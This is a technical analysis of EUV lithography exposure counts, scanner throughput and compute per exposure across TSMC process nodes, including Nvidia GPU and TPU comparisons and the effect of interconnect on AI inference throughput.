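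Patel and Koch found only three layers on 14A where replacing several standard exposures with one High-NA exposure would save money. Changing all three would remove six exposures per wafer, as many as TSMC is thought to have removed between N3B and N3E. Other layers wouldn't save money because a High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a standard one in IBM's data, which makes it cheaper than three standard exposures but more expensive than two. Storms (2025) is more optimistic, estimating a saving of 20% to 35% on critical layers, partly because High-NA scanners can use a lower dose of light.

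A cap on exposures could also make High-NA worthwhile for layers that now take two exposures. But IBM's work suggests that a single High-NA exposure may have difficulty printing the narrow gaps between wire ends, which the standard method makes with a separate cut. IBM proposed using pattern shaping to narrow the gaps.

Intel has already tried substituting High-NA scanners for standard EUV scanners in production. It can print certain 18A layers on either kind with matching yields, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (2026) adds that standard scanners need multiple steps for these layers. The same 18A chip can therefore need different numbers of exposures depending on which scanners the factory uses.

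High-NA scanners are also harder to use for large AI chips because they print only half the usual field at a time, or 26 by 16.5 mm. Nvidia's largest dies do not fit, so a chipmaker would have to join two prints precisely across the middle of the die or divide the design into smaller dies. Bits&Chips reports that TSMC's customers dislike the smaller field and that TSMC has held off on adopting High-NA partly because of the scanners' price. Masks twice as large would restore the full field, but TSMC (2026) and ASML do not expect them to be ready for production until 2033.

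### Why some exposures take longer than others

So far, we have counted every exposure equally, but some take a scanner two or three times as long as others. The main reason is dose, the light energy that reaches each square centimetre of the wafer, measured in millijoules (mJ/cm²). An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so the same dose contains far fewer of them. With so few photons, some spots receive too little light by chance to print properly, and a contact hole might be misshapen or missing. Raising the dose evens out the light, but the scanner has to move more slowly. Smaller features tend to need higher doses, as an analysis on SemiWiki, an industry site, explains.

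ASML rates its older NXE:3400C scanner at 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 mJ/cm² and 135 at 30 mJ/cm². That is 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer. If the time consists of a fixed part for handling and moving the wafer, plus a part proportional to the dose, then

seconds per wafer ≈ 10.2 + 0.55 × dose

At a dose of 60 mJ/cm², the formula gives about 43 seconds per wafer, or 83 wafers an hour. In 2022, Patel wrote that ASML often assumed 20 mJ/cm² in its speed claims, while factories used higher doses and Samsung reportedly went as high as 60.

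This helps explain the gap between ASML's rated speeds of over 200 wafers an hour and the 75 an hour used in the estimate of three and a half scanners per gigawatt. On an NXE:3400C, a dose of just under 70 would cut the speed to 75. The newer NXE:3800E handles over 220 wafers an hour at a dose of 30, according to van Gerven, so it would need a higher dose or more idle time to slow to 75. Still, Frederick Chen (2026), in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, used a large scanner order from the memory maker SK hynix to estimate that real production runs at under 100 wafers an hour. Patel's figure of 75 therefore looks only a little low for a modern fleet.

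Dose also complicates the comparison between N3B and N3E. A SemiWiki forum contributor says the three layers TSMC moved to single patterning on N3E now need high-dose exposures. This is weak evidence, but it makes physical sense, because a single exposure near the scanner's limit has less margin for error.

If every exposure on N3B used a dose of 30, a layer with two exposures would take 53 seconds on an NXE:3400C. A single exposure at a dose of 60 would take 43 seconds, so halving the number of exposures would cut scanner time by only about a fifth. Above a dose of about 78, the single exposure would take longer than the two it replaced. Doses that high are plausible. Chen models a 3 nm via layer at a dose of 89 in *Explaining ppm-level Stochastic Defectivity in a 3nm Via EUV Lithography Process*.

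For a whole wafer, assume that N3E prints six layers once at a higher dose and that its other 13 exposures stay at 30:

N3B: 25 × 26.7 ≈ 668 seconds

N3E, six layers at a dose of 60: 13 × 26.7 + 6 × 43.2 ≈ 606 seconds

N3E, six layers at a dose of 89: 13 × 26.7 + 6 × 59.2 ≈ 702 seconds

N3E needs 24% fewer exposures than N3B in both cases. At a dose of 60, it saves only 9% of the scanner time, and at 89 it takes 5% more. The doses are assumptions, and N3B probably also used doses above 30 on some layers, so the second case is unlikely to describe the real processes. But it shows that a process with fewer exposures can use more scanner time. High-dose single patterning would always help if a rule limited exposures, but if the limit were the number of machines, it would help only when it also saved scanner time.

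Chipmakers can also reduce the time per exposure without changing the number of exposures a process needs. Shilov (2024), in *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*, reports that TSMC doubled the number of wafers each EUV scanner handled per day between 2019 and 2023, partly by adjusting doses and resists. ASML is also working on a light source that is expected to raise power from 600 to 1,000 watts and be ready for production by 2030, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. At a given dose, this would shorten the exposure itself by up to 40% but not the handling time, so high-dose layers would gain the most.

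## Compute per exposure at 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm

TSMC's N5 needs about 14 EUV exposures per wafer and N3E about 19. If exposures are the only thing in short supply, an N3E wafer therefore has to deliver more than 19/14, or about 1.36, times as much compute as an N5 wafer to be worth making. For any two processes A and B, B is the better choice if

compute per wafer on B / compute per wafer on A > exposures per wafer on B / exposures per wafer on A

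To estimate the left side, imagine that a company moves a processor to a newer process without changing its architecture. It keeps the die the same size and fills the space it gains with more copies of the same computing cores. Compute per wafer then changes by

density gain × speed gain × yield ratio

Yield is the share of dies that work. If both processes leave the same number of defects per unit of area, dies of the same size have the same yield, so the yield ratio is 1. A ratio of 1 is a fair starting point for N5 and N3E, which had similar defect levels at the same age.

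Nobody seems to have published this comparison by node, so the ratios below are calculated from published densities, speeds and exposure counts. They are no more certain than those figures.

### Why a whole chip gains less than its logic

Chipmakers usually advertise the density of logic alone. SRAM, the fast memory built into the die itself, and analogue circuits, such as those that send signals off the chip, shrink much less. TSMC's figures for whole-chip density assume a die with 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analogue circuits, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* (2025) explains. For that mix,

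whole-chip gain = 1 / (0.5 / logic gain + 0.3 / SRAM gain + 0.2 / analogue gain)

AnandTech gives N3B 1.7 times the logic density of N5. From Patel and Ahmad come a gain of about 1.05 times for SRAM and TSMC's early claim of 1.1 times for analogue circuits. The whole chip then gains

1 / (0.5 / 1.7 + 0.3 / 1.05 + 0.2 / 1.1) ≈ 1.31

On N3B, a 70% gain in logic density raises the density of the whole chip by only 31%. On N3E, logic density rises by 60% and SRAM density doesn't change. TSMC puts the whole-chip gain for N3E at 30%, slightly above the 26% that the formula gives if analogue circuits shrink as much as on N3B.

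An SRAM cell, which stores one bit, measured 0.027 square micrometres (µm²) on N7 and 0.021 on N5. TSMC reduced it to 0.0199 on N3B but went back to 0.021 on N3E because of yields. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) shows the effect on a hypothetical chip of 10 billion transistors, which shrinks from 56 mm² on N5 to 44 mm² on N3. Its SRAM takes up 12.58 mm² on both, so the whole chip becomes only 1.27 times denser even though its logic becomes 1.38 times denser.

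For N2, TSMC's summary of its 2025 paper, on its research page *Memory*, again gives a cell size of 0.021 µm². The density of the whole memory array rose by about 10%, to 38.1 million bits per mm². At that density, cells of 0.021 µm² cover 80% of the array, leaving 20% for the circuits that read and write them. On N7 those circuits took up about a third of the array, according to Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, so TSMC must have saved the space around the cells. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* reported a smaller cell of 0.0175 µm², which is about what one gets by assuming that the cells shrank instead.

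### The same design on each process

The table compares each process with N5, assuming the standard mix of circuits and equal yields. The speed gains are TSMC's figures at the same power.

| Process | EUV exposures | Chip density | Speed | Compute per wafer | Compute per exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with some EUV | 5 | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.56 to 0.61 | 1.58 to 1.72 |
| N5 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
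| N4P | 14 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| N3B | 25 | 1.31 | 1.12 | 1.47 | 0.82 |
| N3E | 19 | 1.30 | 1.18 | 1.53 | 1.13 |
| N3P | 19 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.68 | 1.23 |
| N2 | 20 to 28 | 1.50 | 1.36 | 2.03 | 1.01 to 1.42 |

At the same speed, N3E delivers about 4% less compute per exposure than N5, because it fits 1.30 times as much circuitry on a wafer but uses 1.36 times as many exposures. It needs to run about 4% faster to match N5. TSMC claims it can run 18% faster, which would put it 13% ahead. But TSMC offers either the higher speed or a power saving of about a third, and a designer cannot have both in full. A company that ran its N3E chips at N5's speed to save electricity would get slightly less compute per exposure than on N5.

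The result also depends on how much of the die is SRAM. If half the die is SRAM and 40% is logic, the whole-chip gain from N5 to N3E falls to about 1.19 times, and N3E's lead shrinks to 3%. With 70% logic and 20% SRAM, the lead grows to about 19%.

However, N4P is a better version of the older process than N5, and TSMC says it is 11% faster. The 6% shrink introduced with N4 did not apply to SRAM cells, so a chip that is half logic probably gained about 3% in density. If N4P still needs 14 exposures, it delivers about as much compute per exposure as N3E. N3P is 4% denser and 5% faster than N3E, so it would deliver about 8% more compute per exposure than N4P.

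N4P versus N3P is the more relevant comparison for AI, because Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia is moving from a version of N4 to N3P. An N3P wafer delivers about 46% more compute than an N4P wafer but uses 36% more exposures, so compute per exposure rises by only about 7%. N3P therefore helps a company short of factory space much more than one short of exposures.

N3B delivers clearly less compute per exposure than N5, because it needs 1.79 times as many exposures for only 1.47 times the compute. A chip made entirely of logic would do slightly better on N3B than on N5, with a compute gain of 1.7 × 1.12 = 1.90, but processors also need memory and connections to other chips. N3B's poor yields reduce its compute per exposure below the figure in the table.

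### How few exposures N2 would need

Compared with N3E, N2 is at least 1.15 times as dense and 15% faster, by the TSMC figures that Jones reports. An N2 wafer therefore delivers about 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32 times the compute, and the most exposures it can use while still matching N3E is

19 × 1.32 ≈ 25

The limit is about 23 exposures against N3P and about 28 against the original N5. TSMC expects N2P, a refined version of N2, to account for most use of the 2 nm node. N2P is 5% faster than N2 but only 18% faster than N3E, so it would raise the limit against either 3 nm process by less than one exposure.

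N2 plausibly needs between 20 exposures and the high 20s, so the published evidence doesn't show whether it is better than 3 nm under a cap. N2 would deliver 15% more compute per exposure than N3P at 20 exposures, but 18% less at 28.

### A 7 nm process with five exposures, or none

Some processes in TSMC's 7 nm family use EUV for a few layers. Five exposures is a reasonable figure for them, because it is the maximum listed for N6, and SemiWiki estimated in 2019 that the EUV version of N7 had about five EUV masks.

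TSMC's *Logic* puts the gain in logic density from N7 to N5 at about 1.84 times, while Angstronomics, a semiconductor analysis site, measured 1.52 times. TSMC bases its claims on layouts of a small Arm processor core. Engineers can make such a core compact and slow or larger and fast, so the ratio depends on which versions TSMC compares.

Angstronomics measured the transistors directly, in electron microscope images of an Apple A15 chip. It then used a formula that Intel's Mark Bohr promoted, which estimates density from two common circuits. A small logic gate with 4 transistors has a weight of 60%, and a larger storage circuit with 32 has a weight of 40%. For each circuit, the formula divides the number of transistors by the area, which is the height of the row times the width:

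N7: (0.6 × 4/4 + 0.4 × 32/20) / (240 nm × 57 nm) ≈ 90.6 million transistors per mm²

N5: (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (210 nm × 51 nm) ≈ 137.6 million transistors per mm²

The numbers under the transistor counts are circuit widths in gate pitches (the distance from one transistor gate to the next). N5 saves one gate pitch per circuit because neighbouring circuits need less separation.

The measured gain seems the better guide to real chips. Apple's A14, the first N5 chip, averages 134 million transistors per mm², close to Angstronomics' figure and far below the 171 million or so that people had calculated from TSMC's claims. The two approaches agree better for N3E, where Angstronomics' 215 million transistors per mm² is 1.56 times its N5 figure and TSMC claims 1.6 times.

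SemiWiki reports that SRAM became 1.35 times denser from N7 to N5 and analogue circuits 1.3 times denser. With these gains, the whole chip becomes 1.54 times denser using TSMC's figure for logic and 1.42 times denser using the measured one. N5 is also about 15% faster, so its wafers deliver 1.6 to 1.8 times the compute of 7 nm wafers. However, they need 14 exposures instead of five, or 2.8 times as many. The 7 nm process therefore delivers 58% to 72% more compute per exposure, and it would still deliver more than N5 if it needed seven exposures. Its advantage is probably slightly larger, because the calculation uses N7's density and speed, and TSMC says N6 improved on both.

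By this measure, 7 nm with some EUV beats every other process in the table, including N2 at 20 exposures. But this requires making nearly four times as many wafers as N3E with the same number of exposures.

N7 itself uses no EUV, so calculating its compute per EUV exposure means dividing by zero. The same is true of any chip without EUV layers, however slow, so the ratio can't measure how good N7 is. The number of N7 wafers depends instead on DUV scanners, factory space, electricity and money. Each N7 wafer does the work of about 0.37 to 0.40 of an N3E wafer, so it saves seven or eight EUV exposures.

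Suppose a company has 1.4 million exposures and room to process 100,000 wafers, and can divide that room freely between processes. In units of one N5 wafer's compute, its choices are:

| What the company makes | Wafers | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Only 7 nm with five EUV exposures | 100,000 | 56,000 to 61,000 |
| Only N5 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Only N3E | 73,700 | 113,000 |
| N3E, then N7 in the remaining space | 73,700 + 26,300 | 128,000 to 129,000 |

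The process with the best compute per exposure now yields the least compute, because it runs out of factory space with 900,000 exposures unused. The mixture yields the most because N3E uses all the exposures and N7 uses the leftover space. Real factories cannot switch lines so freely, but the example shows that the break-even rule identifies the best process only when exposures are the sole limit. It also supports Dwarkesh Patel's proposal to run old 7 nm lines alongside the newest ones.

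### Real chips at 16 bits

Nvidia usually changes design and process together, so comparing existing processors shows which one provides the most arithmetic per exposure, but not which process would provide the most if the designs were equally good.

The rates here are for 16-bit arithmetic, the only kind that all these chips were built to do quickly. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second and the H100 at 989 trillion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* lists 4,000 trillion for Rubin, less than the 5,000 trillion Dylan Patel quoted. The Korean site valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2* puts Rubin at 1.6 times Blackwell, which implies 2,500 trillion for Blackwell. Rubin and Blackwell each have two compute dies, so their rates per die are 2,000 trillion and 1,250 trillion. A Blackwell die is therefore four times as fast as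 an A100, a larger gain than the podcast's rough figures for the slower B100 suggested.

All the dies are about the same size. The A100 and H100 measure 826 and 814 mm², and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each Rubin die at around 800 mm². NVIDIA describes Rubin's dies as reticle limited, meaning about as large as a scanner can print in one field. Taking 800 mm² for all of them, a standard approximation gives

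dies per wafer ≈ π × 300² / (4 × 800) − π × 300 / √(2 × 800) ≈ 88 − 24 = 64

The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second removes the incomplete dies around the edge.

Some of the 64 will have defects. Murphy's model, a common way of estimating yield, gives the share without any as

yield = ((1 − e^(−AD)) / AD)²

where A is the area of the die in cm² and D is the number of defects per cm². The size of the die matters a great deal. In December 2019, TSMC reported an 80% yield for an N5 test chip of about 18 mm². Cutress (2019), in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, worked out that this meant 1.27 defects per cm², and that a 100 mm² phone chip would have yielded only 32%. His figures fit Murphy's model. By August 2020 the process had improved to 0.10 or 0.11 defects per cm², as Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reported.

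At 0.10 defects per cm², an 800 mm² die has a 47% chance of being free of defects, which leaves about 30 good dies per wafer. Nvidia can sell many of the defective dies by switching off faulty cores, so its real yields are higher. If it can sell a similar share of them on each process, the comparison between processes doesn't change.

| Chip | EUV exposures per wafer | Trillion operations a second per die | Trillion operations a second per exposure |
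|---|---|---|---|
| A100 on N7, as made | 0 | 312 | No meaningful value |
| A100 on 7 nm with some EUV (hypothetical) | 5 | 312 | 1,900 |
| H100 on an N5-class process | 14 | 989 | 2,100 |
| Blackwell on an N5-class process | 14 | 1,250 | 2,700 |
| Rubin on N3P | 19 | 2,000 | 3,200 |

Rubin provides 18% more compute per exposure than Blackwell, or 12% more if N3P needs 20 exposures. The 7 nm chip drops from first place to last because Nvidia's later designs do much more arithmetic per die. An old process would therefore be a good use of scarce exposures only if someone designed a new chip for it. Blackwell provides 26% more compute per exposure than the H100, although both use N5-class processes, so that redesign raised it more than the move from Blackwell to Rubin did.

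The table probably overstates Rubin's compute per exposure. According to valley.town, Nvidia moved some of the circuits that communicate with other chips onto separate small dies, which left more room for computing on the two large ones. Transistor counts are consistent with this. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 62% more than Blackwell's 208 billion, but the change of process should make a typical chip only about 31% denser. The rest must come from extra silicon, a larger share of dense logic, or both. If the small dies added 18% to the exposures needed for each Rubin, its lead over Blackwell would disappear.

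The compute per exposure of Google's TPU v7 is harder to estimate because Google has not published the chip's die area. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 could instead make about 1.5 million TPU v7s or 0.7 million Rubins, which is about 13.7 TPUs or 6.4 Rubins per wafer. Google rates the TPU at 2,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so a wafer of TPUs would provide 31,600 trillion, compared with 25,600 trillion for a wafer of Rubins. The two processes need about the same number of exposures, so the TPU would provide about 23% more compute per exposure.

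But 6.4 Rubins per wafer is less than half the 15 that the yield model predicts. Poor yields on N3P seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, since TSMC says N3P yields about as well as N3E. If they did, Blackwell would deliver about twice as much compute per exposure as Rubin. Chiam and colleagues may also be counting the wafers for the processors and network switches that accompany each Rubin, which TSMC makes on 3 nm processes too.

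Smaller number formats favour Rubin much more. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports a fivefold gain over Blackwell in 4-bit arithmetic, but Rubin's figure includes sparsity, which saves work by skipping some of the numbers. Without sparsity, HWCooling expects Rubin to perform 25,000 trillion operations a second, against Blackwell's 10,000 trillion, and Nvidia gives Rubin's rate for 4-bit training as 35,000 trillion. Rubin would then provide 1.8 to 2.6 times as much compute per exposure as Blackwell. Most of that gain comes from the chip's design, because Nvidia doubled the width of its matrix circuits for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones.

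### What happens if the counts or yields are wrong

A difference of a few exposures can change whether N5 or N3E ranks higher. WikiChip's *5 nm lithography process* gives 11 to 13 EUV masks for N5, below the usual figure of 14, while SemiWiki's early estimate was about 15. N3E most likely needs 19 or 20, but 22 is possible. The table shows N3E's compute per exposure divided by N5's, for the same design and equal yields, so N3E is better where the value is above 1.

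| | N3E at 19 | N3E at 20 | N3E at 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 at 11 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| N5 at 13 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| N5 at 14 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| N5 at 15 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 1.05 |

If N3E needs 19 exposures and N5 needs 12 or fewer, N5 delivers more compute per exposure. If N5 needs 11, the ranking of the real chips also reverses, with Blackwell delivering about 8% more 16-bit arithmetic per exposure than Rubin. The case for 14 is stronger than the case for 11, partly because one N5 layer seems to take two exposures. But N3E's lead is too small to rely on without the true counts, which TSMC has. The advantage of 7 nm over N5 is more certain. Even if N5 needs only 11 exposures, a 7 nm process with five would deliver 24% to 35% more compute per exposure.

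Yields matter as much as counts for AI chips because their dies are large. If N3E had 0.12 defects per cm² and N5 had 0.10, the yield of an 800 mm² die would be 41% on N3E and 47% on N5, which would cancel N3E's 13% lead. For a 100 mm² phone chip, the same difference would lower the yield only from 91% to 89%. N5 has had three more years to improve than N3E, so at any given date it probably has slightly fewer defects. Nvidia reduces the effect by selling dies with faulty cores switched off.

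TSMC has given only relative defect figures for N2. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports TSMC's statement that N2 had fewer defects than N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage, two quarters before mass production. It also describes a chart in which N2 starts with more defects than N5, so N2's lead may not hold at every stage. Jones reports average yields above 80% for an N2 memory test array, which he considers excellent for that point in development. However, the array covers only about 7 mm², so its yield is weak evidence for the yield of a die more than a hundred times larger. If N2 had 0.15 defects per cm² when N3E had 0.10, only 34% of N2's 800 mm² dies would be perfect. The maximum number of exposures N2 could use and still match N3E's compute per exposure would then fall from 25 to 18, and every published estimate for N2 is higher than 18.

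## How much of an AI chip's performance comes from its node

The A100's design dates from 2020, so its low compute per exposure is a poor guide to what a new 7 nm chip could do. Nvidia has since improved its number formats, matrix circuits, packaging, memory and networking, and a chip designer could use many of those improvements at 7 nm. A redesign would help much less if most of the progress came from denser and faster transistors. Published figures suggest that a modern 7 nm design could do about a third as much arithmetic per die as Nvidia's Rubin. The gap could be larger when one model is split across many chips.

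### Splitting the gain since the A100

Nvidia's headline figures rose sixteenfold from the A100 to the B200. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, puts the A100 at 1,248 trillion operations a second and the B200 at 20,000 trillion. But the first figure is for 8-bit numbers and the second is for 4-bit ones. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the rate, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, point out. The B200 also has two large dies, while the A100 has one. Removing both effects leaves

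16 / (2 × 2) = 4

This agrees with the 16-bit rates of 1,250 and 312 trillion operations a second per die.

The process accounts for about half of that fourfold gain. By the estimates in the previous section, an unchanged design delivers 1.9 to 2.0 times as much compute per wafer on N4P as on 7 nm. Better design and higher power must supply the other factor of two. The same calculation for Rubin gives

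gain per die: 2,000 / 312 ≈ 6.4

gain from the process, 7 nm to N3P: 2.8 to 3.0

remaining gain: 2.1 to 2.3

If a new 7 nm die kept all of the remaining gain, it would do about 660 to 730 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly a third of the Rubin die's rate. The hypothetical 7 nm chip with five EUV exposures would then move from last to first in the comparison of Nvidia's chips by compute per EUV exposure.

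This estimate is probably optimistic. Part of the remaining gain comes from letting chips draw more power, which a 7 nm chip could copy only with more cooling. Another part comes from moving Rubin's communication circuits onto separate small dies. A 7 nm design could do that too, but the small dies would also take up wafers.

### Why the published splits disagree

Dally has published his own division of Nvidia's progress. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), he compared the K20X of 2012 with the H100 and found a gain of about 1,000 times in ten years:

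16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

His 2024 version adds the B200. It raises the factor for number formats to 32 and the factor for process to 3, and includes another factor of 2 for die size. The product of all the factors is 4,800, close to the total gain of about 5,000 times.

The complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. In Dally's example, fetching and decoding an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a simple 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5. A matrix instruction does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic for the same overhead, so the overhead adds about a quarter to the energy of the arithmetic. These figures are for a 45 nm process, so the saving doesn't require a new node.

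Dally's split is less useful for a comparison with the A100, which already had matrix instructions, 8-bit arithmetic and sparsity. It also seems to understate the process's contribution. *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that circuits shrank about fivefold from 16 nm to 5 nm. Dally's factor of 2.5 covers a longer span, starting at 28 nm, so it can't include all the extra transistors. Nvidia used many of them to build matrix circuits, and Dally counts the resulting gain under instructions. *Area bloating and the future of specialization* (2026) makes the more general point that specialised chips turn plentiful transistors into speed by dedicating them to particular tasks.

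Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress across 1,948 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) released between 2006 and 2021. However, it looked only at 32-bit arithmetic and left out matrix circuits, so it excluded the two largest items on Dally's list. The number of cores alone explained 94% of the variation, but designers can add cores by using smaller transistors, larger dies or simpler cores, and the regression can't separate those causes.

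*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) separates the gains due to better transistors from those due to design and software. It uses the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how much performance a chip should get from its node, die size, clock speed and power, then divides the actual gain by that estimate and credits the remaining factor to design and software. For Bitcoin mining chips, performance per unit of area rose by a factor of 510, with better transistors contributing a factor of 307 and everything else a factor of only 1.7. Frame rates in video games rose by a factor of four to six in six years, but design contributed a factor of only 0.95 to 1.44.

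Neural networks were an exception. On reprogrammable chips, the contribution from design rose by up to six times. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected it to level off as the field matured, as it had for graphics. The factor of 2.1 to 2.3 between the A100 and Rubin, also over about six years, is well above the factor for graphics and well below the early gain for neural networks.

All three of these datasets end before Rubin, and two end before Hopper. Del Sozzo and colleagues have newer figures for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released up to 2025. They kept the number format fixed and found that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years. "Huang's law", which mixes formats, gives a growth rate nearly twice as high. The study did not measure how much of the gain came from the process, and it counted a package with several dies as one GPU. It also found that memory bandwidth doubled only about every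 3.3 to 3.4 years, and a chip gains less from faster transistors the more time it spends waiting for memory.

### What a better node adds when the chip runs a model

*Defying Moore* estimates the effect of that waiting. It divides a chip's running time into work limited by memory bandwidth, by arithmetic and by latency (delays that neither explains). It assumes that a better node leaves memory bandwidth unchanged, so

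speedup = 1 / (memory share + arithmetic share / arithmetic gain + latency share / latency gain)

In the study, language models run 2.9 times as fast at 3 nm as at 12 nm, but only 1.45 times as fast at 3 nm as at 7 nm.

The second figure is probably too low for some work. The study's inputs imply that a 7 nm chip spends about half its time limited by memory. Yet its own measurements of BERT, an early language model, on an A100 put the memory share at 17%, with 73% for arithmetic and 9% for latency. With those shares and the study's scaling figures, the formula gives

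1 / (0.17 + 0.73 / 4.7 + 0.09 / 1.7) ≈ 2.6

The arithmetic gain of 4.7 is also higher than the 2.8 to 3.0 calculated from TSMC's figures for whole chips. Using the lower range reduces the speedup to about 2. The node therefore seems to make a single chip 1.45 to 2.6 times as fast. The high end fits training better, while the low end fits text generation better because processors have to reread a lot of memory for each new piece of text.

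The study also simulated a new 12 nm chip called Galileo. A full-size die did 590 trillion 16-bit operations a second, nearly twice the A100's rate, despite using an older process than the A100. This makes 660 to 730 trillion on 7 nm look plausible. Across a set of standard tests, the simulated chip was 1.4 times as fast as an H100 at running models and 1.1 times as fast at training them, though the H100 was faster at training BERT. These results compare a simulation with real hardware and cover only single-chip performance.

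### The gap between Hopper and Blackwell

Dylan Patel's twentyfold gap between Hopper and Blackwell was for serving DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second to each user. An operator can produce more text in total by serving more users at once, but each user then receives it more slowly, so a fair comparison of total output has to hold the speed per user constant.

SemiAnalysis' public benchmark, InferenceX, does this. The table draws on its comparisons of Blackwell with the H100 and H200, and on SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100*. All results are for DeepSeek R1 with 8-bit numbers at 97 to 100 tokens a second per user.

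| System | Tokens per second per GPU | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | 149 | |
| H200 (Hopper with more memory) | 746 | 5.0 times |
| B200 (Blackwell, eight GPUs on fast links) | 1,429 | 1.9 times |
| GB200 NVL72 (Blackwell, 72 GPUs on fast links) | 4,728 | 3.3 times |

The total gap is 32 times per GPU. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives a gap of 20 times per dollar, the same as Patel's figure.

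The largest step in performance is between the H100 and the H200, two Hopper chips with the same computing die. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. A server with eight H100s holds only 640 gigabytes, so the model has to be split across several servers with slow links between them. A server with eight H200s can hold the whole model.

The B200 has nearly twice the output per GPU of the H200, but it has two large dies and the H200 has one. Output per die is about the same, so at this speed Blackwell's new die adds almost no output per wafer. The final gain in the table comes from connecting 72 GPUs instead of eight. Since every chip in the table uses an N5-class process, the gap comes from memory, silicon area and networking.

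The exact ratios are uncertain. SemiAnalysis warns that some of its per-chip figures count only one group of GPUs in systems that use separate groups to read prompts and write answers. Blackwell's lead also changes with speed, from 11 times at 54 tokens a second to 25 times at 77. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, found a lead of up to 55 times at 75 tokens a second in February. Software updates had doubled the B200's output at some speeds in about four months. They also found that a typical company selling access to DeepSeek R1 ran it at about 35 tokens a second, where Blackwell's lead is likely to be much smaller.

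### Why slower links matter

These are Blackwell's data rates at each distance, from Dally and SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, with Dylan Patel's rough figure for movement within a die:

| Where the data moves | Terabytes per second |
|---|---|
| Within a die | Tens to hundreds |
| Between the two dies in a package | 10 |
| Between a GPU and its memory | 8 |
| Between GPUs in the same rack, each way | 0.9 |
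| Between GPUs in different servers over Ethernet, each way | 0.05 |

The last step is an 18-fold drop, and DeepSeek R1 is especially sensitive to it. Each of its main layers contains 256 small networks called experts and sends every token to eight of them, usually on other GPUs, which then send back the results. With about 60 such layers, this takes roughly 120 rounds of communication per token. A GPU can start calculating while the rest of the data arrives, but if the links are slow, it finishes with the data it has and must wait for more.

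SemiAnalysis compared Blackwell GPUs in groups of 72 and eight, using 4-bit numbers. The larger group produced 1.15 times as many tokens per GPU when each user received 25 tokens a second, 2.2 times as many at 100 and 4.4 times as many at 125. Its advantage disappeared at about 250, because at that speed the system serves so few users that the work fits on eight GPUs.

This supports part of Patel's argument. If a 7 nm die does about a third as much arithmetic, replacing a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs takes roughly 200 to 215 GPUs of the same two-die design, which would fill about three racks of that size. If fast links reach only 72 GPUs, some of the data has to cross the slow links between racks.

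But the node doesn't determine how many GPUs fast links can join. In his 2023 talk, Dally describes a Hopper system that joins up to 256. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, Patel himself says that Google can connect about 8,000 of its TPUs at high bandwidth, although data has to pass through other chips on the way.

The loss also depends on how engineers divide the model. Each token goes to eight experts per layer whether the model's experts are spread over 72 GPUs or 216, so total traffic rises little while the number of links triples. Splitting one large matrix over more chips causes a larger loss, because each chip exchanges about as much data as before but does less of the arithmetic.

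A 7 nm process with five EUV exposures led N3P by 28% to 40% in compute per exposure, so extra communication between chips would have to waste about 22% to 28% of the 7 nm chips' work to cancel that lead. Limiting Blackwell to groups of eight reduced its output by about 13% at 25 tokens a second and 55% at 100. A 7 nm system with large fast-linked groups should lose less than that, but nobody seems to have measured the loss with a modern design, and Huawei's large systems are the nearest real example. On this evidence, 7 nm chips are a safer choice for slow, high-volume work than for fast responses.

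### Which gains could move to 7 nm

| Source of gain | Measured or estimated size | Available to a new 7 nm chip? |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers | 2 times | Yes |
| Better circuit design and higher power, A100 to Rubin | 2.1 to 2.3 times per die | Probably most of it |
| Two dies in a package | 2 times per package | Yes, but with no gain per wafer |
| More and faster memory, H100 to H200 | 5 times in one test | Probably |
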